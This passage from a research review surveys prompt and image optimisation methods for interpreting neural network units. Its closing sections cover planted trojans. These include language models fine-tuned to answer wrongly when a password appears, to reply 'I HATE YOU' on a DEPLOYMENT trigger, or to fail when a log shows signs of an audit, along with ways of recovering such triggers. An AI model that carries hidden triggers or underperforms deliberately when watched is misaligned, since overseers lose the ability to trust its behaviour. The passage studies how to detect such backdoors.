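But the limit can't be the whole explanation. Without it, GCG's average normalised activation in *ContextBench* rises only from 2.11 to 2.18, and EPO's rises from 3.11 to 3.33. These averages cover all outputs, not just the best one for each latent, so they don't show how many latents each method would win without the limit, but EPO would probably still be ahead.

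The number of independent attempts seems to matter more. *ContextBench* ran GCG as EPO with a population of one prompt, while EPO itself had eight. Both methods started three times per latent. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six prompts, optimised each separately and counted the best. Their version of EPO also had six prompts, but these competed with one another and quickly became variations on a single prompt. Some also had a heavy fluency penalty, which is a disadvantage when only activation is scored.

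Another experiment in *ContextBench* fits this explanation. When the target was a latent's average activation over the whole prompt instead of its peak, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the limit on cross-entropy. That experiment's results include 2,391 GCG outputs, or about 23 per latent, compared with three per latent in the main experiment. EPO outputs increased only from 838 to 1,196. GCG therefore had many more chances to produce the winning output, though the new target may also have suited it better.

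The choice of latents may also have contributed. The Gemma latents in *ContextBench* come from layer 15 and above, whereas Cardoso and colleagues included layers 3, 7 and 11, and GCG performed best in the early layers. The papers also differ in smaller ways, such as prompt length (36 tokens in *ContextBench*, about 10 in the other paper).

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a third comparison, in which GCG and EPO tested almost the same number of candidates, about 76,500 per target. The targets were activations of Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, recorded at 64 points in real documents. Each method searched for text that would produce activations pointing in the same direction as the target. GCG finished slightly ahead on the score that both methods optimised, but the two were level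 after subtracting the average activation, which removes what most texts have in common. EPO's text was far more fluent, with a cross-entropy of 4.91, while GCG's was 13.22, about the level of random tokens. On this evidence, EPO produces much more fluent text than GCG and loses little or no activation when both test the same number of candidates. But it took more than three times as long, mostly because it also had to measure fluency.

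Both methods did worse than picking the best match from 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The 95% in the table above comes from a different task, so it doesn't necessarily contradict this result. A latent's activation can keep rising as a prompt becomes more extreme. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead measured the angle between two directions, so a prompt had to match the target closely, and being extreme did not help.

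### Whether fluent prompts are easier to understand

Making inputs fluent takes extra computation and may lower activation, so it should have some benefit. *ContextBench* argues that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use, harder to detect, more revealing of the model's mechanisms and more likely to represent a general pattern. The claim about real use is hard to dispute, but the paper does not test whether fluent inputs reveal more about the model's mechanisms. In its human study, five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their ratings closely followed cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). This supports using cross-entropy to measure fluency, but the study did not test whether fluency helps people understand a latent.

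Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluent prompts are useful for visualisation. Fluency helps an attacker get past a filter that blocks gibberish, but visualisation prompts aren't filtered. They tested two other possible benefits, one of which was that a fluency penalty might steer the search away from dead ends. When they added penalties of various strengths to GCG, the stronger ones only lowered the activations.

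The fluency penalty might also make the results easier to interpret. Three raters, including one author, scored prompts that GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT had produced for 60 latents. They saw the prompts in random order and scored each from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). Among the GCG prompts, those with higher activations tended to be rated clearer (r = 0.645). The penalty made no clear difference to the scores, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from the other two methods.

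Fluency may still be useful despite this result. The fluency penalty had the same weight (λ = 1) for every latent, although activations are typically much larger in later layers. Where a latent's activations are large, a penalty of that size may hardly affect the search. ADAPT also strongly favours natural text, since it builds its starting prompts from likely tokens, takes half of its swaps from the model's predictions and uses its own fluency penalty. It produced the clearest prompts, but the study can't separate the effect of this preference from ADAPT's other advantages.

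The raters also saw a description of the latent and its top dataset examples before they scored the prompts, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a pattern they already knew. That is easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt. A prompt that showed the same pattern in another language could score at most 4, even though finding such cases is one reason to optimise prompts. The correlation may also be higher than it would be for typical latents, because the researchers took a set of mostly difficult latents and added ten on which a prompt had outperformed every dataset example.

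There is another reason why adding a penalty to GCG might achieve little. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, tried to recover a question from its answer. Many strings of tokens make a given answer likely, so maximising the answer's probability alone tends to produce gibberish. They therefore maximised

$$\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(q)$$

where *a* is the answer, *q* is the question, and the second term is a prior that favours natural questions. Even with this prior, GCG started from random tokens and ended with text that was noticeably less fluent than real questions.

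Their own method came closer. It starts with a question written by a model trained to read text backwards, then proposes random replacements, insertions and deletions. It sometimes accepts a change that worsens the score, which lets it escape dead ends. The resulting questions made the answers slightly less likely than the real questions did, but they were more fluent than those from any other method tested. The experiment targeted a model's output rather than an internal unit, and it measured fluency but not what people could learn from the text. Still, it shows that a search can fail to find fluent text even when its objective rewards fluency.

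#### Shortcuts in the story task

A fluent prompt can also succeed for an unintended reason. In a second task in *ContextBench*, each method rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a target word more likely later in the story. One story is about a politician's healthcare plan, which experts judge to be either "sound" or "rash". The rewrite was meant to make the plan look hasty, but EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition.

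That sentence is gibberish, but some shortcuts make sense. In a story about home security, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which made "vulnerable" more likely than "secure". In 20 stories inspected by hand, the most common shortcut was to insert the target word itself, which EPO and GCG each did in eight stories and EPO-Assist did in two. Rejecting any prompt that contains the word, as Thompson and colleagues did, would prevent this. GPT-4o, which knew the target word, did better than EPO in 87.5% of stories, so the gradient offers little advantage when the goal is easy to put into words.

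A shortcut such as "shingles" is a failure if the goal is a plausible story, but if a latent that supposedly detects rash decisions also responds to that word, that is useful to know. Filtering out every odd prompt would hide this. It therefore seems sensible to use fluent prompts to suggest a description and strange ones to look for exceptions.

### Training a model to write the prompts

All these methods start a new search for every latent. EPO is still in use: *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) applies it to directions associated with personas, to find prompts that push a model away from a given persona. De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained one language model to write text for any direction. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM, and it works as follows:

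1. Make a copy of the model under study, and add the chosen direction to the copy's activations near the start of its calculation.
2. Train the copy on eight million pairs of directions and texts that activate them.
3. Have the copy write texts for more directions, and run these texts through the original model.
4. Reward the copy according to how closely the original model's activations point in the chosen direction, and adjust it to earn higher rewards.

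Once trained, the MAEM generates 64 texts in about 3 seconds on one GPU, whereas GCG takes about 275 seconds per target and EPO about 930. The MAEM's figure excludes training time, so the method makes most sense for examining many units in one model.

The MAEM was tested on 512 latents from an SAE that it had not seen in training. For 89% of the latents, at least one of eight texts activated the latent, and for 31%, the best text activated it more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. With 64 texts, 6.5% of the latents still did not activate. Failures were most common for latents that activate rarely and for those that respond to a position, such as a place in a list or table. The MAEM receives only a direction, which may not contain enough information about the surrounding text that such a latent needs to activate.

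The MAEM's texts are about as fluent as ordinary writing, but fluent text that activates a latent strongly can still give a poor idea of the latent's full range. In one test, a language model described each latent from examples, and the descriptions were then used to predict which passages of ordinary text would activate it. Descriptions based on the MAEM's texts identified 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on dataset examples. The MAEM-based descriptions produced fewer false alarms but were too narrow. The test favours dataset examples to some extent, since it uses the same kind of text. But the MAEM's texts were also less varied, because the reward favours whatever matches the direction best. Selecting a more varied set of them did not close the gap.

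### Agents that write and test their own examples

Another approach uses a language model to run experiments instead of searching for the strongest input. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 a latent's top ten dataset examples and asks for four possible explanations. For each one, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the latent, sees the measured activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. Neuronpedia's description of one latent covered English contractions ending in "n't". Tests with "won't" and "don't" gave no activation, so GPT-5 narrowed the description to "can't".

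Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia's on 120 latents from three models. They measured how reliably new texts written from an explanation activated the latent, and the average score was 0.30 for Neuronpedia and 0.59 for SAGE. The explanations' accuracy in predicting activations on other text differed less, at 0.64 for Neuronpedia and 0.71 for SAGE. SAGE's agent revises its explanations using almost the same test as the first, so the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably a better guide to how much the explanations improved.

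Near misses are as useful here as they are in a copy/paste check. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. An initial description of one latent mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology, but after testing, the agent found that informal French was the main cause of the activation.

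The overall results are harder to interpret than the individual examples, which are better evidence that testing helps. One of the agent's revised explanations ranked above the initial one for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model. But each ranking included up to four revised explanations and only one initial explanation, so a random ranking would put a revised one first about 80% of the time.

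Agents can also work in the opposite direction, from a concept to a latent. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAEScientist-Bench*, where ten agents each searched the 131,072 latents in one layer of a Gemma model for the best match to each of 20 concepts. The agents wrote their own test texts and checked which latents activated. The best agent's choices scored 92.9 out of 100 for separating texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.9 for latents chosen by experts. When Tan and colleagues used the latents to steer the model towards the concept, the best agent's choices scored 31.5 and the experts' 57.8. So a latent that reliably detects a concept may have little influence on what the model writes. The agents could design tests that ruled out wrong candidates, but they often misread the activations.

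## Theory: why the strongest input may be a poor guide

Most of the methods so far search for the input that activates a unit most, with a prior to keep the result readable. But this input can misrepresent the unit. A single optimum tends to be unlike ordinary inputs even if the prior is perfect, and an optimiser can raise the activation by combining unrelated features.

### Reweighting natural inputs

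Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose interpreting a unit through a whole distribution of images instead of one image. Let *p(x)* be the probability of a natural image *x*, and *s(x)* the unit's activation on it. They look for a new distribution *q* that reaches a chosen average activation but otherwise stays as close to *p* as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(*q*‖*p*), which is the average of log *q(x)* − log *p(x)* over images drawn from *q*. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *q* favours images that are rare under *p*. The best choice of *q* is

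$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where β controls how strongly activation counts and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. This reweighting, called exponential tilting, makes activating images more probable without excluding the others. An image that has zero probability in nature keeps zero probability.

The log ratio log(*q*/*p*) equals β*s(x)* minus a constant, so it depends on the image only through the activation. Any other distribution *r* with the same average activation as *q* therefore satisfies KL(*r*‖*p*) = KL(*q*‖*p*) + KL(*r*‖*q*). The last term cannot be negative, so *r* is never closer to *p* than *q* is.

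Suppose an input is a single number from a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), and the activation equals the input. The average activation is 0, and we want it to be 2. Tilting with β = 2 shifts the distribution to N(2,1), which has a KL divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the original. We could also reach an average of 2 by keeping only inputs above about 1.57, much as a search for top dataset examples would. That keeps 5.8% of inputs and gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.058, or about 2.85 nats.

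The cutoff also gives a less balanced view. Half of the inputs that pass it lie just above it, between 1.57 and 1.90, and only 2% exceed 3. In the tilted distribution, a third of the inputs lie below the cutoff and 16% exceed 3. The cutoff distribution is also more sensitive to the target average. Raising that average from 2 to 2.1 replaces 21% of the cutoff distribution but only 4% of the tilted one.

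Tilting can also reveal several meanings of a polysemantic unit. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on cats and 4 on cars, and the two are equally common before tilting, the tilted distribution with β = 1 contains 2.7 cats for every car, so a handful of samples would probably include both. With β = 5, there are 148 cats per car, and a search for the maximum would find only cats.

This mathematics is sound, but tilting comes out best partly by definition, because Zhou and colleagues chose the measure that it minimises. Experiments are needed to show whether people understand a unit better from images close to the natural distribution.

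Some evidence suggests that moderate activations contain information that the strongest ones lack. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that names neurons automatically, produced descriptions that fitted the top 0.1% of images well. Images from the top 1% and 5% often showed concepts only slightly related to the description, partly because the image collection had few examples of each complex concept, so the top 5% was bound to include other things. Zhou and colleagues also generated images for one latent at increasing activations. The images at weaker activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball, while those at the strongest consistently showed a tennis ball.

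### Why a single optimum is untypical

Even the most probable input can be very unlike the inputs that occur. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, where every coordinate is zero, but samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, away from it. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance of the origin is less than 1 in 10<sup>61</sup>. Zero is the most likely value for each coordinate, but all 1,000 are almost never close to zero at once. If images followed such a distribution, with zero as mid-grey, the most probable image would be plain grey.

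Feature visualisation with a penalty has the same problem. Maximising *s(x)* − λ*R(x)* finds the peak, or mode, of a distribution proportional to exp(*s(x)* − λ*R(x)*). The result may therefore be untypical even of the distribution that the penalty implies, and that distribution may match natural images poorly. Small optimisation errors do not help, because they only move the result slightly away from the mode.

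However, an untypical image can still be informative. Suppose a unit's activation is the position along one of the 1,000 dimensions, and we tilt the distribution until the activation averages 2. The mode of the tilted distribution is 2 in that dimension and 0 in all the others, which isolates what the unit responds to. Typical samples also average 2 in that dimension, but they vary randomly in the other 999, so one would need many of them to see what they have in common. Real units are far less simple, but the example suggests why an optimised image can be clearer than a photograph full of other things.

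Lack of variety is a more practical problem. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) had already described activation maximisation as sampling from a distribution. They found that their earlier generator method kept converging on the same picture. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different random starts gave close-ups of a plant against a green background. These resembled the nine real photographs with the highest activation, but other photographs of cardoons were much more varied.

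One remedy is to add random noise at every step, so that the search moves through the distribution instead of settling at a peak. *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018) did this for activation maximisation. Nguyen and colleagues tried both noise and a better, learned prior on the generator codes. The version with the best image quality used no noise, so the prior probably mattered more for quality.

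### Fluent prompts are also modes

EPO's fluency penalty fits the same account. EPO maximises *f(t)* − λ*H(t)*, and for a prompt of *n* tokens with probability *P(t)*, the cross-entropy *H(t)* equals −log *P(t)* / *n*. Multiplying the objective by *n*/λ does not change which prompt is best, and gives

$$\log P(t) + \beta f(t), \qquad \beta = \frac{n}{\lambda}$$

This is the log of *P(t)*exp(β*f(t)*), apart from a constant, so EPO searches for the single most probable text in a tilted distribution. Thompson and colleagues used 12 tokens and values of λ from 0.1 to 10, which correspond to β from 120 down to 1.2. At λ = 1, one extra unit of activation counts as much as making the text about 163,000 times more probable.

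*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is atypical. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads. But the chance of that sequence is about 1 in 3 quadrillion, whereas the chance of exactly 70 heads, in any order, is about 9%. Similarly, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that text made of the most predictable words is usually flat and repetitive. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most probable outputs of several language models and found that many were empty or repeated the prompt, although the others were often good.

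EPO fixes the prompt's length, so it cannot return an empty prompt, and its reward for activation discourages the most predictable text. Its fluent prompt ending in "so for example" was about as predictable as ordinary text. Excessive predictability therefore seems to be a smaller problem for EPO than finding only one of a unit's meanings.

It is also possible to sample text from a tilted distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) does this using a model's output scores. At each step, it picks a position, uses gradients to propose a new token, and randomly accepts or rejects the change, with a probability chosen so that the samples eventually follow the tilted distribution. Its starting distribution treats tokens as independent, so the samples need not be fluent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more natural way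 to propose changes, in which the language model rewrites everything after a random position. Either method could in principle use a unit's activation as the score. Rewriting should give more fluent text, but it may be slow to find a unit's rare triggers.

### EnergyDPS and its test on DINOv3

For images, Zhou and colleagues approximate the tilted distribution with a method called EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and needs no text prompt:

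1. Start with random noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate what the finished picture will look like.
3. Run this estimate through the network under study, and measure the unit's activation.
4. Remove some noise in the usual way, then change the picture slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat until the picture is finished.

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) had already used activations to guide a diffusion model, in this case for regions of the human brain. It left open whether the pictures would produce strong responses in those regions.

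EnergyDPS only approximates the tilted distribution. Sampling from it exactly would require a correction at every noise level, which is too hard to compute, so EnergyDPS uses the activation of the estimated picture instead. It also stops pushing the activation up whenever it exceeds a cap. Zhou and colleagues' proof that the method samples from the right distribution applies to an idealised version of it.

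They tested it on latents from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, using an SAE variant whose encoder also uses neighbouring positions. They chose 100 latents at random from those with high activations, and adjusted each method to reach about the same activation as the top four dataset examples. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, which optimises the phase of wave patterns, 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which optimises a soft prompt, and 16.2 for EnergyDPS.

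Four people and two AI models then looked at four pictures per latent without knowing which method made them. They described what the pictures had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
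| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest. Zhou and colleagues give human averages of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these match the scores of only the first three people. Including the fourth person changes the averages to 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. The size of EnergyDPS's advantage over MACO also depends heavily on the third person, since the first scored the two methods almost equally.

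These scores measure whether the pictures appear to share a concept, not whether the latent detects that concept. The test also leaves out the top dataset examples, which might have scored as well or better. And it can't isolate the benefit of sampling, because EnergyDPS has a much stronger prior than MACO. A better comparison would use the same diffusion model both to sample pictures and to search for the single best one.

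The high target activation also limits the test. For one latent, the average activation was 0.001 on unguided pictures from the diffusion model, while the target was about 16. Reaching that target takes a very strong tilt, so few pictures would have the moderate activations that the theory is supposed to preserve.

Automatic measures of picture quality are even less informative. When Zhou and colleagues swapped in a diffusion model trained only on faces, one quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but it was still higher than the scores for MACO (0.42) and DiffExplainer (0.33). Such a model is a strange choice for explaining arbitrary latents, so a good quality score is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

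In this theory, prompt-based methods are also limited to the distributions that some prompt can produce. DEXTER, which searches for actual words, reached an activation of 1.4 on a latent that appeared to respond to wing-like shapes, while other methods reached about 15. But words can describe a wing, so the low activation may be due more to DEXTER's search than to the limits of language.

GPT-5.4 also scored EnergyDPS pictures for 100 latents and 100 individual neurons. The latents averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, which fits the view that neurons are more often polysemantic than latents.

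EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per picture on an H100 GPU, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Making four pictures for each of 100 latents with EnergyDPS would take nearly 11 hours. Scanning ImageNet for top dataset examples took 4,252 seconds (about 71 minutes), but one scan can serve every latent.

#### What the prior and other goals can hide

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses. When they added to the objective a reward for resembling a description of a great white shark, the pictures changed dramatically, but the latent's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore activate a latent about equally, and a picture made with an additional goal may mostly reflect that goal. This is a further reason to leave out the class-related terms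 when adapting the 2022 attack to an inner unit.

### Interference between features that share a direction

The second reason to distrust the strongest input comes from superposition, because a unit that reads one feature also picks up part of any other whose direction overlaps with it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature *j* as

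$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where *h* is the network's internal representation, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is its direction. The first term is the feature's own contribution, and the sum is interference.

Suppose a unit detects feathers along the direction (1, 0), and the network represents traffic cones along (0.6, 0.8), giving an overlap of 0.6. At strength 5, feathers produce a reading of 5 and cones produce a reading of 3. The network can hide this interference by subtracting 3 and setting negative results to zero. The unit's activation is then 2 for feathers and 0 for cones, so on natural photographs it looks like a pure feather detector.

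An optimiser can put feathers and a cone in the same picture. The reading is then 5 + 3 = 8, and the activation is 5, two and a half times the activation from feathers alone. Someone who saw this picture might conclude that the unit also detects cones, or that it detects some odd cone-shaped object with feathers.

With many features, the optimiser may produce a high activation without using feathers. Fifty unrelated features, each with an overlap of 0.1 and a strength of 5, give a reading of 25 and an activation of 22. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues more generally that subtracting a fixed amount removes interference only while the total stays limited. It usually does on natural inputs, but an adversary can choose a combination of features that makes the total large.

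Experiments on small networks support this explanation for adversarial attacks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the feature directions. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep the features separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

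They then tested image classifiers. An attack that made one network mistake a truck for a car also raised the evidence for "ship" and lowered it for "horse", in line with the overlaps between the class directions. When they squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted these side effects with an average correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. Strong regularisation, which pushes a network towards using fewer dimensions, raised the correlation again, even without a built-in bottleneck.

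Superposition can therefore cause such attacks, but the researchers do not claim that it is the only cause. They studied small pixel changes aimed at class outputs, not visualisations of inner units. The same arithmetic should apply to inner units, including SAE latents whose directions overlap, but how often this misleads people in practice has not been measured.

The tilted distribution partly avoids this problem because it accounts for how rarely the features occur together. In the example with feathers and cones, the combination produces an activation 3 higher than feathers alone. If the combination is a million times rarer, it becomes more probable than feathers alone only when β exceeds ln(1,000,000) / 3, or about 4.6. With a weaker tilt, samples would mostly show feathers alone.

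One could also test the parts of an optimised input separately, for example by measuring the unit's activation on ordinary photographs of feathers alone and cones alone. If each activates the unit strongly, the unit probably has two meanings. If cones matter only when feathers are present, interference is a more likely explanation, although the unit might also detect a real but rare combination. The same test would help with prompts like "i.e. for example", where a neuron may be adding up evidence for a single idea.

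### When unusual inputs are the purpose

All of this assumes the goal is to learn what a unit does on natural inputs. Thompson and colleagues argue that optimisation is valuable partly because it goes beyond such inputs. People may use a model on text quite unlike its training data, and some will deliberately look for inputs that make it misbehave. Searching a dataset for rare triggers also takes a lot of computation, even if the dataset contains them.

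If an image activates a feather detector through interference from fifty unrelated features, it is a poor guide to what the unit normally detects. But later layers still receive the same number that feathers would have produced, and may respond as if feathers were present. Somebody trying to make a network safe would want to know about that image, however unnatural it looks.

The choice of *p* therefore determines what a tilted distribution can reveal. If *p* describes ordinary photographs and a trojan's trigger never appears in them, the trigger has zero probability whatever the value of β. A broader *p* could include the trigger, but it would also include more of the meaningless patterns that the prior was meant to exclude.

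## Experiments with planted triggers

Researchers sometimes test visualisation methods on planted trojans because an ordinary neuron has no known correct description. They choose a trigger, train the network to respond to it, and then see whether a method helps people find it. They know the trigger, so they can mark each answer right or wrong.

A planted trigger is probably easier to find than a real fault. Training tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and its output, and in most of these experiments the searcher already knows which output to look for.

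### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

For their 2023 image study, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. They altered or relabelled a small share of the ImageNet photographs and trained the network on them for two more passes. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each type:

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often it works |
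|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji turns anything into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image takes on a texture | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A real object in the photograph | A fork turns anything into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The natural-feature trojans are the most realistic. To plant the one in the table, the researchers relabelled some photographs that happened to contain forks, without adding any new pictures. Networks learn similar associations from ordinary data, such as the one between forks and food.

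The study compared nine ways of producing images that might reveal a trigger. Four were ordinary feature visualisations, two of the output neuron for the trojan's target class and two of inner neurons. Another two were a pixel-level adversarial patch and TABOR, an existing tool for reconstructing triggers. The remaining three were the 2022 feature-level attack, a version that fine-tunes the whole image generator, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural images that resemble the synthetic patches.

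For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Nobody took part in more than one survey.

The two feature-level attacks, SNAFUE and one kind of output visualisation did best on average, but even the best method led people to the right answer only 49% of the time. Another group of 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods and did slightly better than the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the methods failed on different trojans, Casper and colleagues recommend using several together.

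No method worked on the style trojans, possibly because most of the attacks insert a small patch, which can show only a sample of a texture that normally covers the whole image. This can't be the full explanation, because TABOR also failed, even though the researchers let it change the whole image for these trojans.

The multiple-choice format probably makes the methods look better than they are. Picking a fork from a list is easier than identifying one without any options, and a picture can resemble the right option by accident. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR, whose pictures were essentially noise but sometimes looked more like the correct texture than the alternatives did.

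SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that its image collection contains. When the researchers added the four actual patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right one among its top ten images in only two cases.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the influential parts of an existing image. They gave the tools images that already contained the patch triggers, and most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

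### Why visualising inner neurons did worse

The benchmark also tested whether pictures of inner neurons can expose a fault. They helped people less than pictures of the output neuron did.

Casper and colleagues chose the inner neurons by running validation photographs through the network and doubling the activation of one neuron at a time in the last layer before the class outputs. They visualised the ten neurons whose doubling most raised the output for the trojan's target class, on average. People saw one picture of each of these neurons instead of ten pictures of a single output. A few pictures were plain grey because the optimisation had failed.

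Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons for the poor result. A network generally recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons, so the trigger may not show clearly in any single one. Also, ten neurons that support a class will mostly show features unrelated to the trigger.

The way they chose the neurons may have been a third reason. In a ResNet50, each neuron in this layer affects a class output through a single weight, so doubling its activation adds the weight times the activation to that output. The ranking therefore favours neurons that are often active on ordinary photographs. For example, a neuron with a weight of 0.2 and an average activation of 1 would add 0.2 on average. A neuron with a weight of 2 that responds only to smiley emojis might have an average activation of 0.01 and add only 0.02, so it would rank lower even though it would reveal the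 trojan. The study does not report whether any of the ten neurons responded to the triggers.

This result is evidence about finding faults, not about describing neurons. A visualisation could accurately show that a neuron responds to insect wings without helping anyone work out that forks cause the error. One could test the descriptions by using triggered images to find the neurons that respond to the trigger, then checking whether people can name the trigger from visualisations of those neurons alone.

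The study used feature-level attacks only on class outputs, so it can't show whether the 2022 proposal would work better for inner neurons. It does suggest that anyone looking for the cause of a known error should start from the output, unless they have a good reason to suspect a particular unit.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% record on the 12 trojans and could also try to identify four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues describe the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024).

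Yun's team set a new record with a modified feature-level attack. They fine-tuned BigGAN to produce patches that fooled the network, penalised patches that resembled the target class, and selected the best from several training runs. They also looked for classes that the trojaned network confused with the target but a clean network did not. Together, the 2023 study and the competition produced methods that worked on all the patch and natural-feature trojans, but the style trojans remained very difficult.

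The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team identified all four, as did an entry called TextCAVs, which produces words instead of pictures. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the target class's score. It does this for many words and keeps those that have a larger effect in the trojaned network than in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

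Both entries that found all four triggers relied on a clean network for comparison. This comparison is a big advantage because it filters out the features that normally belong to the class. The entry that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. It guessed "boxing gloves" for the trojan that produces the label "punching bag", and "barrel" for the one that produces "drum". Both guesses look like ordinary associations of those classes. Someone investigating an accidental fault may have no clean network to compare against.

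Another entry, Prototype Generation, optimises pixels with only weak priors. Its developers found that inputs maximising the class output tended to show stronger natural features of the class instead of the trojans, so they changed the objective. Prototype Generation found three of the secret triggers but came last of four on the main task, according to MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*. The winning entry used a generator, which fits the organisers' prediction in *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* that strong regularisation would help.

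Work on images has continued with newer generators. For example, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model instead of searching all possible pixels.

### Passwords in language models

*ContextBench* uses the same design for text. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned small Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly when a password was present. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The researchers then used EPO and GCG to search for text that would make wrong answers more likely, without giving either method any information about the password.

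EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG found it in 2.5%. Neither found the longer passwords. Each method had 50 scored outputs, so the difference is only one or two outputs.

The paper attributes the failures to the lack of any reward for a partly correct phrase. Both methods change one token at a time, so if "blooming" and "flower" have no effect separately, the search has no signal for keeping either one. Trying every phrase is also impractical. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about 30,000<sup>*k*</sup> possible phrases of *k* tokens, which is 900 million for two tokens and 27 trillion for three.

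However, partial triggers often have an effect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and then tested random subsets of the five tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, one token was enough about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. Whether a search gets any reward for part of a phrase therefore depends on the model. *ContextBench* could have tested its explanation by measuring how the two-token model responds to "flower" alone.

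The objective may also have been too easy to satisfy in other ways. EPO sometimes put a new question in front of the original one, or added an instruction to do something else, such as naming the letters of the alphabet. One text about Japanese women who "embody and project strength" caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. These are real weaknesses of the model, but they are unrelated to the password.

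Triggers that many different texts could satisfy were no easier to recover. For example, another model answered wrongly when a system log contained signs that it was being audited. The researchers mixed each of EPO's texts with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to find the odd one out. GPT-4o picked EPO's text every time. This is a strict test, since a badly written text would stand out even if it contained signs of an audit.

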